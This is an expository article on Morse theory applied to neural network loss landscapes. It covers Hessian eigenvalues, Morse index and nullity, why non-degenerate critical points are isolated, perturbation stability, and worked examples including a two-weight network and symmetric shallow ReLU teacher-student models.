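# Non-degenerate critical points, Morse indices and isolation in neural network loss landscapes

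## What are critical points, the Hessian and the Morse index?

A critical point of a function is a point where its slope is zero in every direction, like the bottom of a valley, the top of a hill or the middle of a mountain pass. For a neural network, the function is the loss, which depends on the network's parameters and measures how badly the network fits its training data. Training searches for parameters with low loss and slows down near critical points, so the shape of the loss around them matters. The usual tools for describing that shape come from Morse theory, a branch of mathematics that began in the 1920s, and use the function's second derivatives. If these satisfy a condition called non-degeneracy at a critical point, a single whole number, the Morse index, determines what kind of point it is.

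### The loss as a function of the parameters

A neural network turns an input x into an output by passing it through layers of simple units. Its parameters are adjustable numbers: weights, which multiply the signals travelling between units, and biases, which shift them. θ denotes the list of all the parameters, and d is their number. In *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026) treat the network as one function Φ(θ, x) of parameters and input. Training changes θ while the data stay fixed, and using the trained network means holding θ fixed and varying x.

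The data are pairs of inputs xᵢ and desired outputs yᵢ, and the loss adds up the network's errors on them. Bottman, Cooper and Lerario (2023), in *How Regularization Affects the Geometry of Loss Functions*, define it (in slightly different letters) as

L(θ) = ζ(Φ(θ, x₁) − y₁) + … + ζ(Φ(θ, xₙ) − yₙ),

where ζ is some fixed measure of error, such as the square. The loss landscape, as Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define the term, is the graph of this function. Hills and valleys are only an aid to the imagination here. One example network of Bottman and colleagues has one input, three hidden units and one output, and even that has ten parameters, so its landscape is a surface over a ten-dimensional space.

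### Gradient, Hessian and curvature

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of the d first partial derivatives of the loss. It points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent, the basic training method, steps in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small number called the learning rate. The critical points of the loss are the parameter settings where the gradient is zero, so they are exactly the settings that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

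A zero gradient does not distinguish a valley floor from a pass. For that one needs the Hessian H, the d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second partial derivative of L with respect to θᵢ and θⱼ. For a small displacement v from θ, Taylor's theorem gives

L(θ + v) = L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·v + ½ vᵀHv + remainder,

with a remainder that shrinks faster than the square of the length of v. At a critical point the gradient term drops out, and the Hessian term is the first one left.

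The Hessian of a smooth loss is symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has d mutually perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_d, its eigenvectors, which it merely stretches: Huᵢ = λᵢuᵢ. The stretching factors λᵢ are the eigenvalues. If the displacement v goes a distance t₁ along u₁, t₂ along u₂ and so on, then at a critical point

L(θ + v) − L(θ) = ½(λ₁t₁² + … + λ_d t_d²) + remainder.

Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. The loss bends upwards in that direction if the eigenvalue is positive and downwards if it is negative. If the eigenvalue is zero, the loss is flat in that direction to second order.

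All of this assumes that the second derivatives exist. They may not exist in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLU), which turn a signal u into max(0, u). For example, suppose a network with a single weight w outputs max(0, w) for the input 1, and the desired output is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, it equals ½(max(0, w) − 1)². This is a parabola for positive w and constant at ½ for negative w. At w = 0 the slope jumps from 0 to −1, so the loss has no gradient there and therefore no Hessian. Bottman and colleagues exclude ReLU networks for their lack of smoothness and assume units with smooth responses, such as tanh, the sigmoid or softplus (a rounded ReLU).

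### Index, nullity and the three types of point

The Morse index of a critical point is the number of negative eigenvalues of the Hessian there, counted with multiplicity. The nullity is the number of zero eigenvalues. A critical point is non-degenerate if its nullity is zero, and degenerate otherwise.

The index of a non-degenerate critical point determines whether it is a local minimum, a local maximum or a saddle. Suppose the index is 0, so that all eigenvalues are positive, and let m be the smallest of them. The quadratic part of the expansion is then at least ½m times the squared length of v. Close enough to the point, the remainder is smaller than that, so the loss rises in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If the index is d, the same argument with the signs reversed shows that the point is a local maximum. For any index from 1 to d − 1, the loss falls along at least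 one direction and rises along at least one other, so the point is a saddle. A non-degenerate critical point of the ten-parameter network above could therefore have any of eleven indices, nine of which belong to saddles.

Maullin-Sapey and Davenport (2025), in *Regularity Conditions for Critical Point Convergence*, compare the Morse index with another way to classify critical points, the homological index. In two dimensions, this is the signed number of turns the gradient makes along one loop around the point. It is −1 for an ordinary saddle but 1 for both a minimum and a maximum. The Morse index distinguishes all three in any number of dimensions, but it requires second derivatives and, as Maullin-Sapey and Davenport define it, exists only where no eigenvalue is zero. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of high-index saddle dynamics for degenerate saddle points on critical manifolds*,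 define the index at every critical point and state the nullity alongside it. This wider definition is more practical for neural networks, which have many zero eigenvalues, although the index alone then no longer determines the type of critical point.

A critical point is isolated if some ball around it contains no other critical point. Every non-degenerate critical point is isolated, a consequence of the inverse function theorem. A smooth function whose critical points are all non-degenerate is a Morse function. (Whether a network's output is a Morse function of its input, with the weights held fixed, is a separate question, which Kuehn and Kuntz (2026), in *Analysis of the Geometric Structure of Neural Networks and Neural ODEs*, take up, and an answer to it does not settle whether the loss is a Morse function of the parameters.)

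The Morse index is named after the American mathematician Marston Morse, who studied non-degenerate critical points in a 1925 paper. *The Critical Points of a Function of n Variables* (Morse, 1931) extended this work to critical points of every kind. Morse was interested in how the topology of the region where a function lies below a given level changes as that level rises. The topology can change only when the level passes a critical value, which is the function's value at a critical point. The standard textbook is Milnor's *Morse Theory* (1963), from which Bottman and colleagues take their definitions for neural networks.

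### What a zero eigenvalue leaves open

The second-order test classifies a critical point by the signs of its Hessian eigenvalues. It can fail when an eigenvalue is zero, because the quadratic part of the Taylor expansion vanishes along that eigenvector and the function's behavior there depends on the remainder. The four functions below all have a critical point at the origin with eigenvalues 2 and 0, so each has index 0 and nullity 1 there.

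| Function | Behaviour along the y-axis | The origin is | Isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y⁴ | rises both ways | a minimum | yes |
| x² − y⁴ | falls both ways | a saddle | yes |
| x² + y³ | rises one way, falls the other | a saddle | yes |
| x² | constant | a minimum, tied with its neighbours | no |

The Hessian can't distinguish these four cases because it is the same matrix in all of them. The table also shows that an isolated critical point can be degenerate, since the origin is the only critical point of each of the first three functions and is degenerate in each.

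"Saddle" here means any critical point that is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Usage varies, and Maullin-Sapey and Davenport would class the origin of x² + y³ separately, as an undulation point, because the gradient arrow makes no net turn around it. Both saddles in the table are non-strict, meaning that their Hessians have no negative eigenvalue and their downhill directions show up only in higher derivatives. The monkey saddle, x³ − 3xy², is an extreme case because its Hessian at the origin is the zero matrix. Three valleys run down from the origin, two for the monkey's legs and one for its tail.

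The Hessian can sometimes determine the type of a critical point even when it has a zero eigenvalue. One negative eigenvalue rules out a minimum, as Petersen and Zech point out, and by the same reasoning one positive eigenvalue rules out a maximum. A critical point with both is therefore a saddle, regardless of how many other eigenvalues are zero. The test is inconclusive only when some eigenvalues are zero and the rest, if any, all have the same sign, as happens at a degenerate minimum.

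### A network with two weights

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with no biases and no nonlinearity. It multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Train it on a single example, input 1 with desired output 1, and the loss is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2.

Losses of this form also arise in larger linear networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that a linear network with one hidden layer, given uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and suitable starting weights, learns as a collection of independent pairs (a, b). Each pair has a loss of this form, with the number 1 replaced by the strength of one input-output correlation in the data.

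The two partial derivatives are

∂L/∂a = b(ab − 1) and ∂L/∂b = a(ab − 1).

Both vanish if ab = 1. If ab is anything else, they vanish only when a and b are both zero. The critical points are therefore the origin and the whole curve ab = 1, a hyperbola with two branches. Differentiating once more gives the Hessian:

```
H =  |   b²      2ab − 1 |
     | 2ab − 1     a²    |
```

At the origin, the Hessian's diagonal entries are 0 and its off-diagonal entries are −1. Its eigenvalues are −1, along the direction (1, 1), and +1, along (1, −1). Along a = b = t, the loss is ½ − t² + t⁴/2, which falls at first as t moves away from 0. Along a = t, b = −t, it is ½ + t² + t⁴/2, which rises. The origin is therefore a non-degenerate saddle of index 1. Like every non-degenerate critical point, it is isolated, and the nearest other critical points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), at a distance of √2.

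On the curve the off-diagonal entries are 1, because ab = 1. The determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0 and the sum of the diagonal entries is a² + b², so the eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction (a, −b), which is tangent to the curve, and the positive one to (b, a), which is perpendicular to it. Every point of the curve therefore has index 0 and nullity 1, and the second-order test is inconclusive there. But the loss is a square, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero everywhere on the curve, so all these points are global minima. They are degenerate and not isolated, like the origin of x² in the table.

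The network computes the same function at every point of the curve, but the curvature of the loss varies greatly between points. The positive eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, derives the corresponding formula for any loss that depends on two weights only through their product, and notes that the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, has no upper limit along such a curve of minima.

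The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue on the curve but not at the origin, which can be explained by the way Petersen and Zech split the Hessian of a squared loss into two parts. The first part comes from the first derivatives of the network's output, here (b, a), and has the entries b², ab, ab and a². The second part is the error, ab − 1, times the matrix of second derivatives of the output, which has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. On the curve the error is zero, so only the first part remains. Because the network has a single output, this part has curvature in only one direction, and since there are two weights, the other direction must be flat. At the origin the first part is zero, so the Hessian equals the second part, which has no zero eigenvalue there.

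Along the line a = b from the saddle to a minimum, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 3s − 1 in the direction (1, 1) and 1 − s in the direction (1, −1), where s = ab. The same formula appears in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026). The eigenvalues are −1 and 1 at the origin, where s = 0, and 2 and 0 at the point (1, 1), where s = 1. At s = 1/3, the first eigenvalue is zero but the gradient is not. The gradient also points along (1, 1), so the Hessian maps it to zero. A point where this happens is called gradient-flat. Every critical point is trivially gradient-flat, but this point is not critical, so a singular Hessian is not evidence of a critical point.

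The two kinds of critical point also affect training differently. Saxe and colleagues show that a² − b² stays constant when the training steps are very small, so the weights move along a hyperbola until they reach the curve ab = 1. Only weights that start on the line a = −b move to the origin, and the slightest push off that line sends them to a minimum instead. Which minimum they reach depends on where they started.

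The smallest network with a hidden layer therefore has both an isolated non-degenerate saddle and degenerate minima that form a continuum, so its loss is not a Morse function. The saddle becomes degenerate when the network gets deeper. With a third weight, the loss is (abc − 1)²/2, and its Hessian at the origin is the zero matrix. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (2024) derives the same zero Hessian for linear networks of any width with more than one hidden layer, where the origin is in general a non-strict saddle.

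## Why is a non-degenerate critical point isolated?

At a critical point the gradient is zero, and the Hessian determines how fast the gradient grows with distance from the point. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, the gradient grows immediately in every direction, so there is no other critical point nearby. A more careful version of this argument also gives a radius within which there is no other critical point.

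### The gradient as a map

Let p be a non-degenerate critical point of a smooth loss L with d parameters, and let H be the Hessian at p. The gradient is a map that takes each parameter setting θ to a list of d numbers, ∇L(θ), and the Hessian is the derivative of this map, since its row i contains the derivatives of the i-th component. For a small displacement v, therefore,

∇L(p + v) = Hv + remainder,

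with a remainder that shrinks faster than |v|, the length of v.

Let m be the smallest absolute value among the eigenvalues of H, which is positive because p is non-degenerate. Since H scales each eigenvector direction by a factor of at least m, the length of Hv is at least m|v|. At every other point close enough to p, the remainder is shorter than m|v| and cannot cancel Hv, so the gradient is not zero there.

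The inverse function theorem gives a stronger result. If a continuously differentiable map has an invertible derivative at a point, the map is one-to-one on some neighbourhood of that point. Applied to the gradient map, this means that no two points near p have the same gradient, zero or otherwise. For two distinct points near p, the difference between their gradients is the average Hessian along the segment joining them, multiplied by the displacement from one to the other. That average is close to H, so it is also invertible, and because the displacement is non-zero, the gradients must differ.

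The two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)²/2 shows both cases. Near its saddle at the origin, the gradient is approximately (−b, −a), which is different for every point (a, b). On the curve of minima ab = 1, the Hessian is singular, so the theorem does not apply. The gradient map is not one-to-one there, because it sends the whole curve to zero.

### How far away is the next critical point?

The inverse function theorem does not specify the size of the neighbourhood. For that one needs to know how fast the Hessian changes. Suppose that at distance r from p it differs from H by at most Kr, where the size of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. Now suppose that p + v is another critical point. The gradient is zero at both ends of the segment from p to p + v, so

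0 = ∇L(p + v) − ∇L(p) = ∫₀¹ H(p + sv)v ds = Hv + ∫₀¹ [H(p + sv) − H]v ds.

The two terms on the right cancel, so they have the same length. The length of Hv is at least m|v|. The length of the integral is at most ∫₀¹ Ks|v|² ds = ½K|v|². Hence m|v| ≤ ½K|v|², and dividing by |v| gives

|v| ≥ 2m/K.

No other critical point lies closer to p than 2m/K. Ferreira (2010) derives the same radius for the zeros of general maps in *Local convergence of Newton's method under majorant condition*. Newton's method, which searches for a zero by repeatedly solving a linear approximation, is guaranteed to converge to p only if it starts within 2m/(3K) of p.

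The function x² − x³ shows that no larger radius follows from m and K alone. Its second derivative is 2 − 6x, so m = 2 at the origin, K = 6 and the radius is 2/3. Its first derivative is x(2 − 3x), so the only other critical point is exactly 2/3 from the origin.

For the saddle of the two-weight network, m = 1. The Hessian at distance r from the origin differs from H by at most 3r²/2. Within a ball of radius R that is at most (3R/2)r, so one can take K = 3R/2. The best choice of R is 2/√3, which rules out other critical points within about 1.15 of the saddle. The nearest ones are actually at √2, or about 1.41. (Putting 3r²/2 directly into the integral, instead of replacing it with Kr, gives √2 exactly.)

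The guarantee is almost useless when m is small. With K = 10, the radius is 0.2 for m = 1, 0.002 for m = 0.01 and 0.0000002 for m = 0.000001. In the last case the point is isolated, but isolation within so small a radius makes no difference to a training run that takes longer steps. The radius 2m/K is only a lower bound, so the next critical point may be much farther away.

Small eigenvalues occur at real isolated minima. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained small networks to imitate a target network of the same form. Their loss is an average over Gaussian inputs, which smooths out the kinks of the ReLU units around the points they examined. With six hidden units, 3 of 1,000 runs ended near a spurious minimum, where the smallest Hessian eigenvalue was about 0.0047. The radius there is about 0.0094/K, which is roughly 0.01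 if K is 1 and 0.001 if K is 10.

A training run, however, stops near a critical point and almost never exactly at one. Safran and Shamir therefore had to prove that a true minimum was nearby. Let ε be the length of the gradient that remains where the run stops, and let B bound the third derivatives. A step of length t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

−εt + ½mt² − ⅙Bt³.

If ε is small enough compared with m²/B, this is positive at some small distance t. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius t than at its centre, so the point of lowest loss in the ball lies in its interior and is a local minimum. They checked the conditions by computer, using arithmetic with guaranteed precision, and located the minimum to within 1.12 × 10⁻⁷.

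### The Morse lemma

Near a non-degenerate critical point, a suitable change of coordinates removes the remainder of the Taylor expansion altogether. This is the Morse lemma. If p has index q, there are smooth coordinates y₁, …, y_d on some neighbourhood of p, all zero at p, in which

L = L(p) − y₁² − … − y_q² + y_{q+1}² + … + y_d².

The Morse–Bott lemma is the corresponding result for curves and surfaces of critical points.

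The proof is short in one dimension. Suppose f has a critical point at 0 and f(0) = 0. Then f(x) = x²h(x) for some smooth function h, with h(0) = f″(0)/2. If f″(0) is not zero, h keeps its sign near 0, and y = x√|h(x)| is a coordinate in which f is y² or −y². For x² − x³ this gives y = x√(1 − x), which increases with x only up to the other critical point, x = 2/3, where y stops being a valid coordinate.

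In d dimensions, Milnor writes the function as a sum of terms xᵢxⱼhᵢⱼ(x), where the values hᵢⱼ(0) form half the Hessian, and then completes the square in one variable after another. Each step divides by a coefficient that must be nonzero. Because the Hessian is invertible, a linear change of the remaining variables can always make this coefficient nonzero.

For the saddle of the two-weight network, the coordinates

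y₁ = ½(a + b)√(1 − ab/2) and y₂ = ½(a − b)√(1 − ab/2)

turn the loss into ½ − y₁² + y₂².

The change of coordinates only relabels points, so each point keeps its loss, and minima and saddles keep their type and index. The region below any given loss also keeps its topology, which is why the index is useful for counting critical points by topological means. In the new coordinates, the components of the gradient are −2yᵢ or 2yᵢ. They all vanish only at the origin, so the critical point is isolated. Milnor derives isolation this way, as a corollary of the lemma.

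Changing coordinates from θ to y does, however, alter distances, angles and the sizes of the eigenvalues, which all become 2 or −2. A saddle with eigenvalues −0.001 and 1,000 has the same normal form as one with eigenvalues −1 and 1, although gradient descent leaves the first far more slowly. The Morse lemma therefore determines what kind of critical point p is, but not how long training will spend there. The direction of steepest descent also depends on how distance is measured, so a gradient descent path in θ is generally not a gradient descent path in y.

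### What happens when the loss changes slightly?

A non-degenerate critical point survives small changes of the loss. Add a small multiple of another smooth function P, so that the new loss is L + tP. Its critical points solve the equation

∇L(θ) + t∇P(θ) = 0.

At t = 0, θ = p is a solution, and the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to θ is H, which is invertible. By the implicit function theorem, the equation has exactly one solution θ(t) near p for every small t, and this solution varies smoothly with t. Its initial velocity is −H⁻¹∇P(p), so the critical point moves by at most about t|∇P(p)|/m. The Hessian eigenvalues also change continuously. None is zero at t = 0, so none changes sign for small enough t, and the index stays the same.

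New training data change the loss in this way. Suppose L is the average loss over n examples, and we add one more example with loss ℓ. The new average is L + (ℓ − L)/(n + 1), so t is 1/(n + 1). If n is 999 and the gradient of ℓ at p has length 1, the critical point moves by at most about 0.001 when m = 1. When m = 0.001, the estimate is 1, which is too large for the linear approximation to be reliable.

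Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, proved a version of this result for all the critical points in a ball at once. They compared the training loss with the population loss, which is the average loss over the data distribution. They assumed that the population loss is "strongly Morse", meaning that its gradient is longer than ε on the boundary of the ball, and that wherever the gradient is shorter than ε, every Hessian eigenvalue has an absolute value of at least η. Given enough examples and some bounds on the noise, the critical points of the two losses then correspond one to one with high probability, and each pair has the same index. The points in each pair are at most of order (1/η)√(d log n / n) apart, so a small eigenvalue weakens this guarantee too.

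The number of examples must exceed the number of parameters by at least a logarithmic factor, which rules out overparameterised networks. The requirement that no eigenvalue be close to zero is also restrictive. *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk* (2019) establishes a correspondence without this requirement and applies it to problems such as recovering a matrix from a few measurements.

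A degenerate critical point can vanish or split in two under a small perturbation. The function x³ has one critical point, at 0, where the second derivative is zero. Adding a small tilt tx changes the derivative to 3x² + t. If t is positive, there is no critical point, and if t is negative, there are two, a maximum at −√(−t/3) and a minimum at √(−t/3). These two points are surprisingly far apart relative to the size of the tilt. For example, t = −0.0003 puts them at −0.01 and 0.01.

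The two-weight network has both kinds of point, so one can watch a single tilt act on each. Add εa to its loss, and the critical points must satisfy

b(ab − 1) + ε = 0 and a(ab − 1) = 0.

The second equation holds only if a = 0 or ab = 1. If ab = 1, the first equation reduces to ε = 0, so the entire curve of minima disappears for any nonzero ε. If a = 0, then b = ε, so the saddle has moved from the origin to (0, ε). It still has index 1.

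### Isolated does not mean non-degenerate, or unique

The converse of the theorem is false. Some of the earlier examples, such as x² + y⁴, have an isolated, degenerate critical point, as do x⁴ and the monkey saddle x³ − 3xy², whose gradient (3x² − 3y², −6xy) is zero only at the origin.

Adding a small linear term, or tilt, affects x⁴ and the monkey saddle differently from a function with a non-degenerate critical point. Adding tx to x⁴ leaves a single minimum but moves it by the cube root of t/4, so a tilt of 0.004 moves it by 0.1. Any tilt, however small, splits the monkey saddle into two ordinary saddles. Knowing that a critical point is isolated therefore does not show that it will keep its position or type when the data change.

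A degenerate critical point can also fail to be isolated without lying on a curve of critical points. Milnor gives the example of the smooth function defined by e^(−1/x²) sin²(1/x) for x ≠ 0 and by 0 at x = 0. Its other critical points are separate from one another but accumulate at the origin.

A non-degenerate critical point is the only critical point in some neighborhood, but there can be others elsewhere in parameter space. Each hidden neuron has a list of incoming and outgoing weights, plus a bias if the network uses them. If two neurons in the same layer exchange lists, the network still computes the same function, so a critical point where the two lists differ has a copy elsewhere. The exchange only reorders the parameters, so the Hessian at the copy has the same eigenvalues, and the copy has the same index and nullity. If a layer has k hidden neurons whose lists are all different,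 there are k! copies, counting the original, which is 6 for three neurons and 3,628,800 for ten. If the activation function is odd, like tanh, reversing the sign of everything in a neuron's list also leaves the network's function unchanged, which multiplies the number of copies by 2ᵏ.

Training runs do land on different copies of the same minimum. In Safran and Shamir's experiments with six hidden units, the three runs that found a spurious minimum reached the same point up to the order of the neurons, to within about 10⁻⁸.

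In deeper networks the factorials multiply. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, consider networks with just enough neurons to reach zero loss, and assume that the minimum is unique apart from such exchanges. With three hidden layers of four neurons each, there are then 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 isolated global minima. (They also prove that one extra neuron in each layer is enough to join all these minima into a single connected set.)

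The radius 2m/K limits how close the copies can be. If the lists of two neurons differ by a vector of length δ, exchanging them moves the point a distance of √2δ. The copy is also a critical point, so √2δ must be at least 2m/K, and m is therefore at most Kδ/√2. So if two neurons are nearly identical and K is not large, at least one Hessian eigenvalue must be close to zero.

### Are most functions Morse functions?

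Morse functions are dense among smooth functions, meaning that every smooth function has Morse functions arbitrarily close to it, at least on any bounded region. Adding a small random linear function is enough to produce one. Lerario (2011) gives the standard proof in a few lines in *Plenty of Morse functions by perturbing with sums of squares*.

Adding a linear term a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d to a smooth function f of d variables adds the constant vector a to the gradient and leaves the Hessian unchanged. The critical points of the new function are the points where ∇f = −a, and one of them is degenerate only if the Hessian of f is singular there. So the new function fails to be Morse only if −a is a value that the gradient map takes at some point where its derivative, the Hessian, is singular. By Sard's theorem, the set of such values has volume zero. The new function is therefore Morse for almost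 every a, including almost every very small a.

The idea behind Sard's theorem is that a map flattens space where its derivative is singular. A unit cube can be divided into s⁻ᵈ small cubes of side s. If a small cube contains a point where the derivative is singular, the map sends it into a thin slab, whose thickness is of order s² and whose other d − 1 dimensions are of order s. The slab's volume is at most of order sᵈ⁺¹, so all such slabs together have a volume at most of order s, which tends to zero as the cubes shrink.

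None of this implies that a particular network has a Morse loss. The proof relies on tilts in every direction, but a network's loss can change only in the ways its data allow. Kuehn and Kuntz use a precise criterion for a family of functions of x that depends on adjustable quantities v. If the matrix of mixed second derivatives with respect to v and x has full rank everywhere, almost every function in the family is Morse. For a training loss, x would be the parameters and v the data. To meet the criterion, small changes to the data would have to be able to push the gradient in every direction at every parameter setting.

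In the two-weight network they cannot. Its output depends on the weights only through ab, so the gradient is a multiple of (b, a) for any data. Failing the criterion does not settle the matter, since it is sufficient but not necessary. Lerario shows that adding a₁x₁² + … + a_dx_d² also makes a function Morse for almost every choice of coefficients, although the criterion fails where a coordinate is zero. (Regularisers of this form use the same result.) But here one can check every possible data set directly. With squared error, inputs xᵢ that are not all zero and desired outputs yᵢ, the loss is

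½c(ab − t)² + constant, where c = Σxᵢ² and t = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ².

If t is not zero, every point of the curve ab = t is a degenerate minimum. If t is zero, the minima fill both axes, which cross at the origin. If all the inputs are zero, the loss is constant. So no data set gives this network a Morse loss, although adding almost any linear term to the loss would make it Morse.

In larger networks too, swapping neurons doesn't stop a critical point from being isolated, because it carries the point to a separate copy. But some changes to the weights can be arbitrarily small and still leave the output unchanged, and these carry a critical point to others arbitrarily close to it. *From Global to Local* (2025) lists several, including multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number. Such changes explain how Bottman and colleagues can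 describe Morse functions as typical among smooth functions and also report that the unregularised loss of a deep nonlinear network is typically not Morse.

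## Which neural networks have non-degenerate critical points?

A ReLU unit can be rescaled only if the weights on both sides of it are adjustable, so rescaling is impossible in a network with fixed output weights. The best-understood neural network with non-degenerate critical points has fixed output weights. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, calculated the Hessian eigenvalues at its global minimum and at three families of spurious minima, and found that all of these eigenvalues are nonzero.

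The network has k hidden ReLU units, or neurons, and simply adds up their outputs:

f_W(x) = max(0, w₁·x) + … + max(0, w_k·x).

Training adjusts only the weight vectors w₁, …, w_k, which form the rows of a matrix W. The network learns to imitate a fixed network of the same form, called the teacher, with weight vectors v₁, …, v_k. The loss is

L(W) = ½ E[(f_W(x) − f_V(x))²],

where E is the average over all inputs x whose d components are independent standard Gaussian variables. The teacher's weight vectors have length one and are perpendicular to one another. In the basic case d = k, one can choose coordinates in which V is the identity matrix, so that the teacher's i-th neuron outputs max(0, xᵢ). The network then has k² parameters, and W = V is a global minimum with zero loss. This is the problem in which Safran and Shamir found their spurious minima.

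### How averaging smooths the loss

For a single input x, the loss has a kink wherever wᵢ·x = 0 for some neuron i. Each input puts its kink in a different place, and averaging over all inputs smooths the kinks out. Multiplying out the square turns the loss into a sum of averages of the form E[max(0, u·x) max(0, v·x)], one for each pair of weight vectors. Each average equals

|u||v| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π,

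where θ is the angle between u and v. This expression has continuous second derivatives as long as neither vector is zero. Its third derivatives break down where the two vectors are parallel, as happens at W = V, where every neuron is parallel to its counterpart in the teacher. The loss is therefore twice continuously differentiable at W = V but not smooth, as Arjevani and Field note. Two derivatives are enough for the inverse function theorem, and so for isolation.

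### The eigenvalues at the global minimum

At W = V the error is zero for every input, so the Hessian contains only the part that comes from the first derivatives of the output, as on the curve of minima in the two-weight network. The derivative of the output with respect to w_p is x if x_p is positive, and zero otherwise. The Hessian consists of k × k blocks, one for each pair of neurons p and q. Each block is the average of xxᵀ over all inputs, with xxᵀ set to zero for inputs that do not activate both neurons. If p = q, half of the inputs activate the neuron, and the block has ½ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If p and q differ, a quarter of the inputs activate both neurons, and the block has ¼ on its diagonal and 1/(2π) in the two entries that link x_p with x_q, since both are positive for these inputs.

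Let A be a matrix of weight changes, where A_{pi} is the change in neuron p's weight on input i, and let cᵢ be the sum of column i. For p ≠ i, the blocks give

(HA)_{pi} = ¼A_{pi} + ¼cᵢ + A_{ip}/2π.

Suppose that the diagonal entries and column sums of A are all zero. If A is antisymmetric, meaning A_{ip} = −A_{pi}, the Hessian multiplies it by ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.0908. If A is symmetric, the factor is ¼ + 1/(2π), or about 0.4092. For k = 20, these antisymmetric matrices form a space of dimension 171, and the symmetric ones form a space of dimension 170. So at least 341 of the 400 eigenvalues equal one of these two values.

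The Hessian at W = V has so few distinct eigenvalues because the problem is highly symmetric. Renumbering the neurons leaves the loss unchanged, and so does renumbering the inputs, since neither the Gaussian distribution nor the teacher's sum depends on the order of the inputs. Applying the same renumbering to both leaves W = V unchanged, so if A is an eigenvector of this Hessian, every version of A renumbered in this way is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

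Arjevani and Field use representation theory, the mathematics of how symmetries act on spaces, to split the k² directions into the smallest subspaces that renumbering maps to themselves. Two have dimension 1, three have dimension k − 1, and the other two are the large ones above. The Hessian can mix only subspaces of the same kind, so it reduces to a 2 × 2 matrix, a 3 × 3 matrix and two single numbers. The Hessian therefore has at most seven distinct eigenvalues, however large k is.

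The 2 × 2 matrix, for example, describes changes that add a to every diagonal weight and b to every other weight. It maps (a, b) to another such pair:

```
|  1/2 + (k−1)/2π     (k−1)/4     |
|       1/4          k/4 + 1/2π   |
```

For k = 20 its eigenvalues are 2.9792 and 5.7039.

One eigenvalue of the 3 × 3 matrix happens to equal ¼ − 1/2π as well. For k of at least 6, the Hessian at the global minimum therefore has exactly six distinct eigenvalues, all positive:

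| Eigenvalue | Value at k = 20 | Multiplicity | Multiplicity at k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ − 1/2π | 0.0908 | k(k − 1)/2 | 190 |
| about ¼ | 0.2609 | k − 1 | 19 |
| ¼ + 1/2π | 0.4092 | k(k − 3)/2 | 170 |
| about k/2π − 0.347 | 2.9792 | 1 | 1 |
| about (k + 1)/4 | 5.2391 | k − 1 | 19 |
| about k/4 + 0.847 | 5.7039 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplicities for k = 20 add up to 400, the dimension of the Hessian. The eigenvalues add up to 200, which matches the sum of the Hessian's 400 diagonal entries of ½. The 21 largest eigenvalues contribute more than half of this total. They belong to directions in which many neurons change their weights on the same input together, so their effects on the output reinforce each other.

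If there are more inputs than neurons, each extra input adds k eigenvalues, all at least ¼, so the global minimum is still non-degenerate.

### Spurious minima that are isolated

The same method works at spurious minima, provided they are symmetric enough. At a type A minimum, neuron i has a weight close to −1 on input i, where the teacher has 1, and weights of about 2/k on all the other inputs. Each neuron points roughly opposite to its teacher neuron, but the network's output is still close to the teacher's because max(0, u) = max(0, −u) + u. The large weights produce the terms max(0, −xᵢ). The small ones add about 2/k times the sum of all the inputs to each active neuron, and since about half of the k neurons are active, these contributions add up to roughly the missing sum of the xᵢ. The number of active neurons is rarely exactly k/2, so some error remains, and the loss tends to ½ − 1/π,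 or about 0.182, as k grows.

At a type II minimum, only one neuron points the wrong way and the others nearly match the teacher. The loss is about (½ − 2/π²)/k, or 0.297/k, which is roughly 0.015 for k = 20. (At the third family, type I, one neuron is right and all the others are wrong, and the loss tends to the same constant as for type A.)

Arjevani and Field prove that for k ≥ 6 all Hessian eigenvalues at these minima are positive. Type A minima have the full symmetry of the global minimum and seven distinct eigenvalues. Type II minima have less symmetry because renumbering must leave the odd neuron in place. They have twelve distinct eigenvalues.

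| | Global minimum | Type A | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for large k | 0 | about 0.182 | about 0.297/k |
| Distinct eigenvalues | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Smallest eigenvalue at k = 20 | 0.0908 | 0.0345 | 0.0551 |
| Largest eigenvalue at k = 20 | 5.7039 | 5.6114 | 5.6856 |
| Number of copies | k! | k! | k · k! |

These spurious minima are therefore isolated, and gradient descent that starts close enough to one, with small enough steps, converges to it. The last row of the table, from *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2021), counts the copies of each minimum that renumbering neurons and inputs produces. With six neurons there are 720 global minima, 720 type A minima and 4,320 type II minima.

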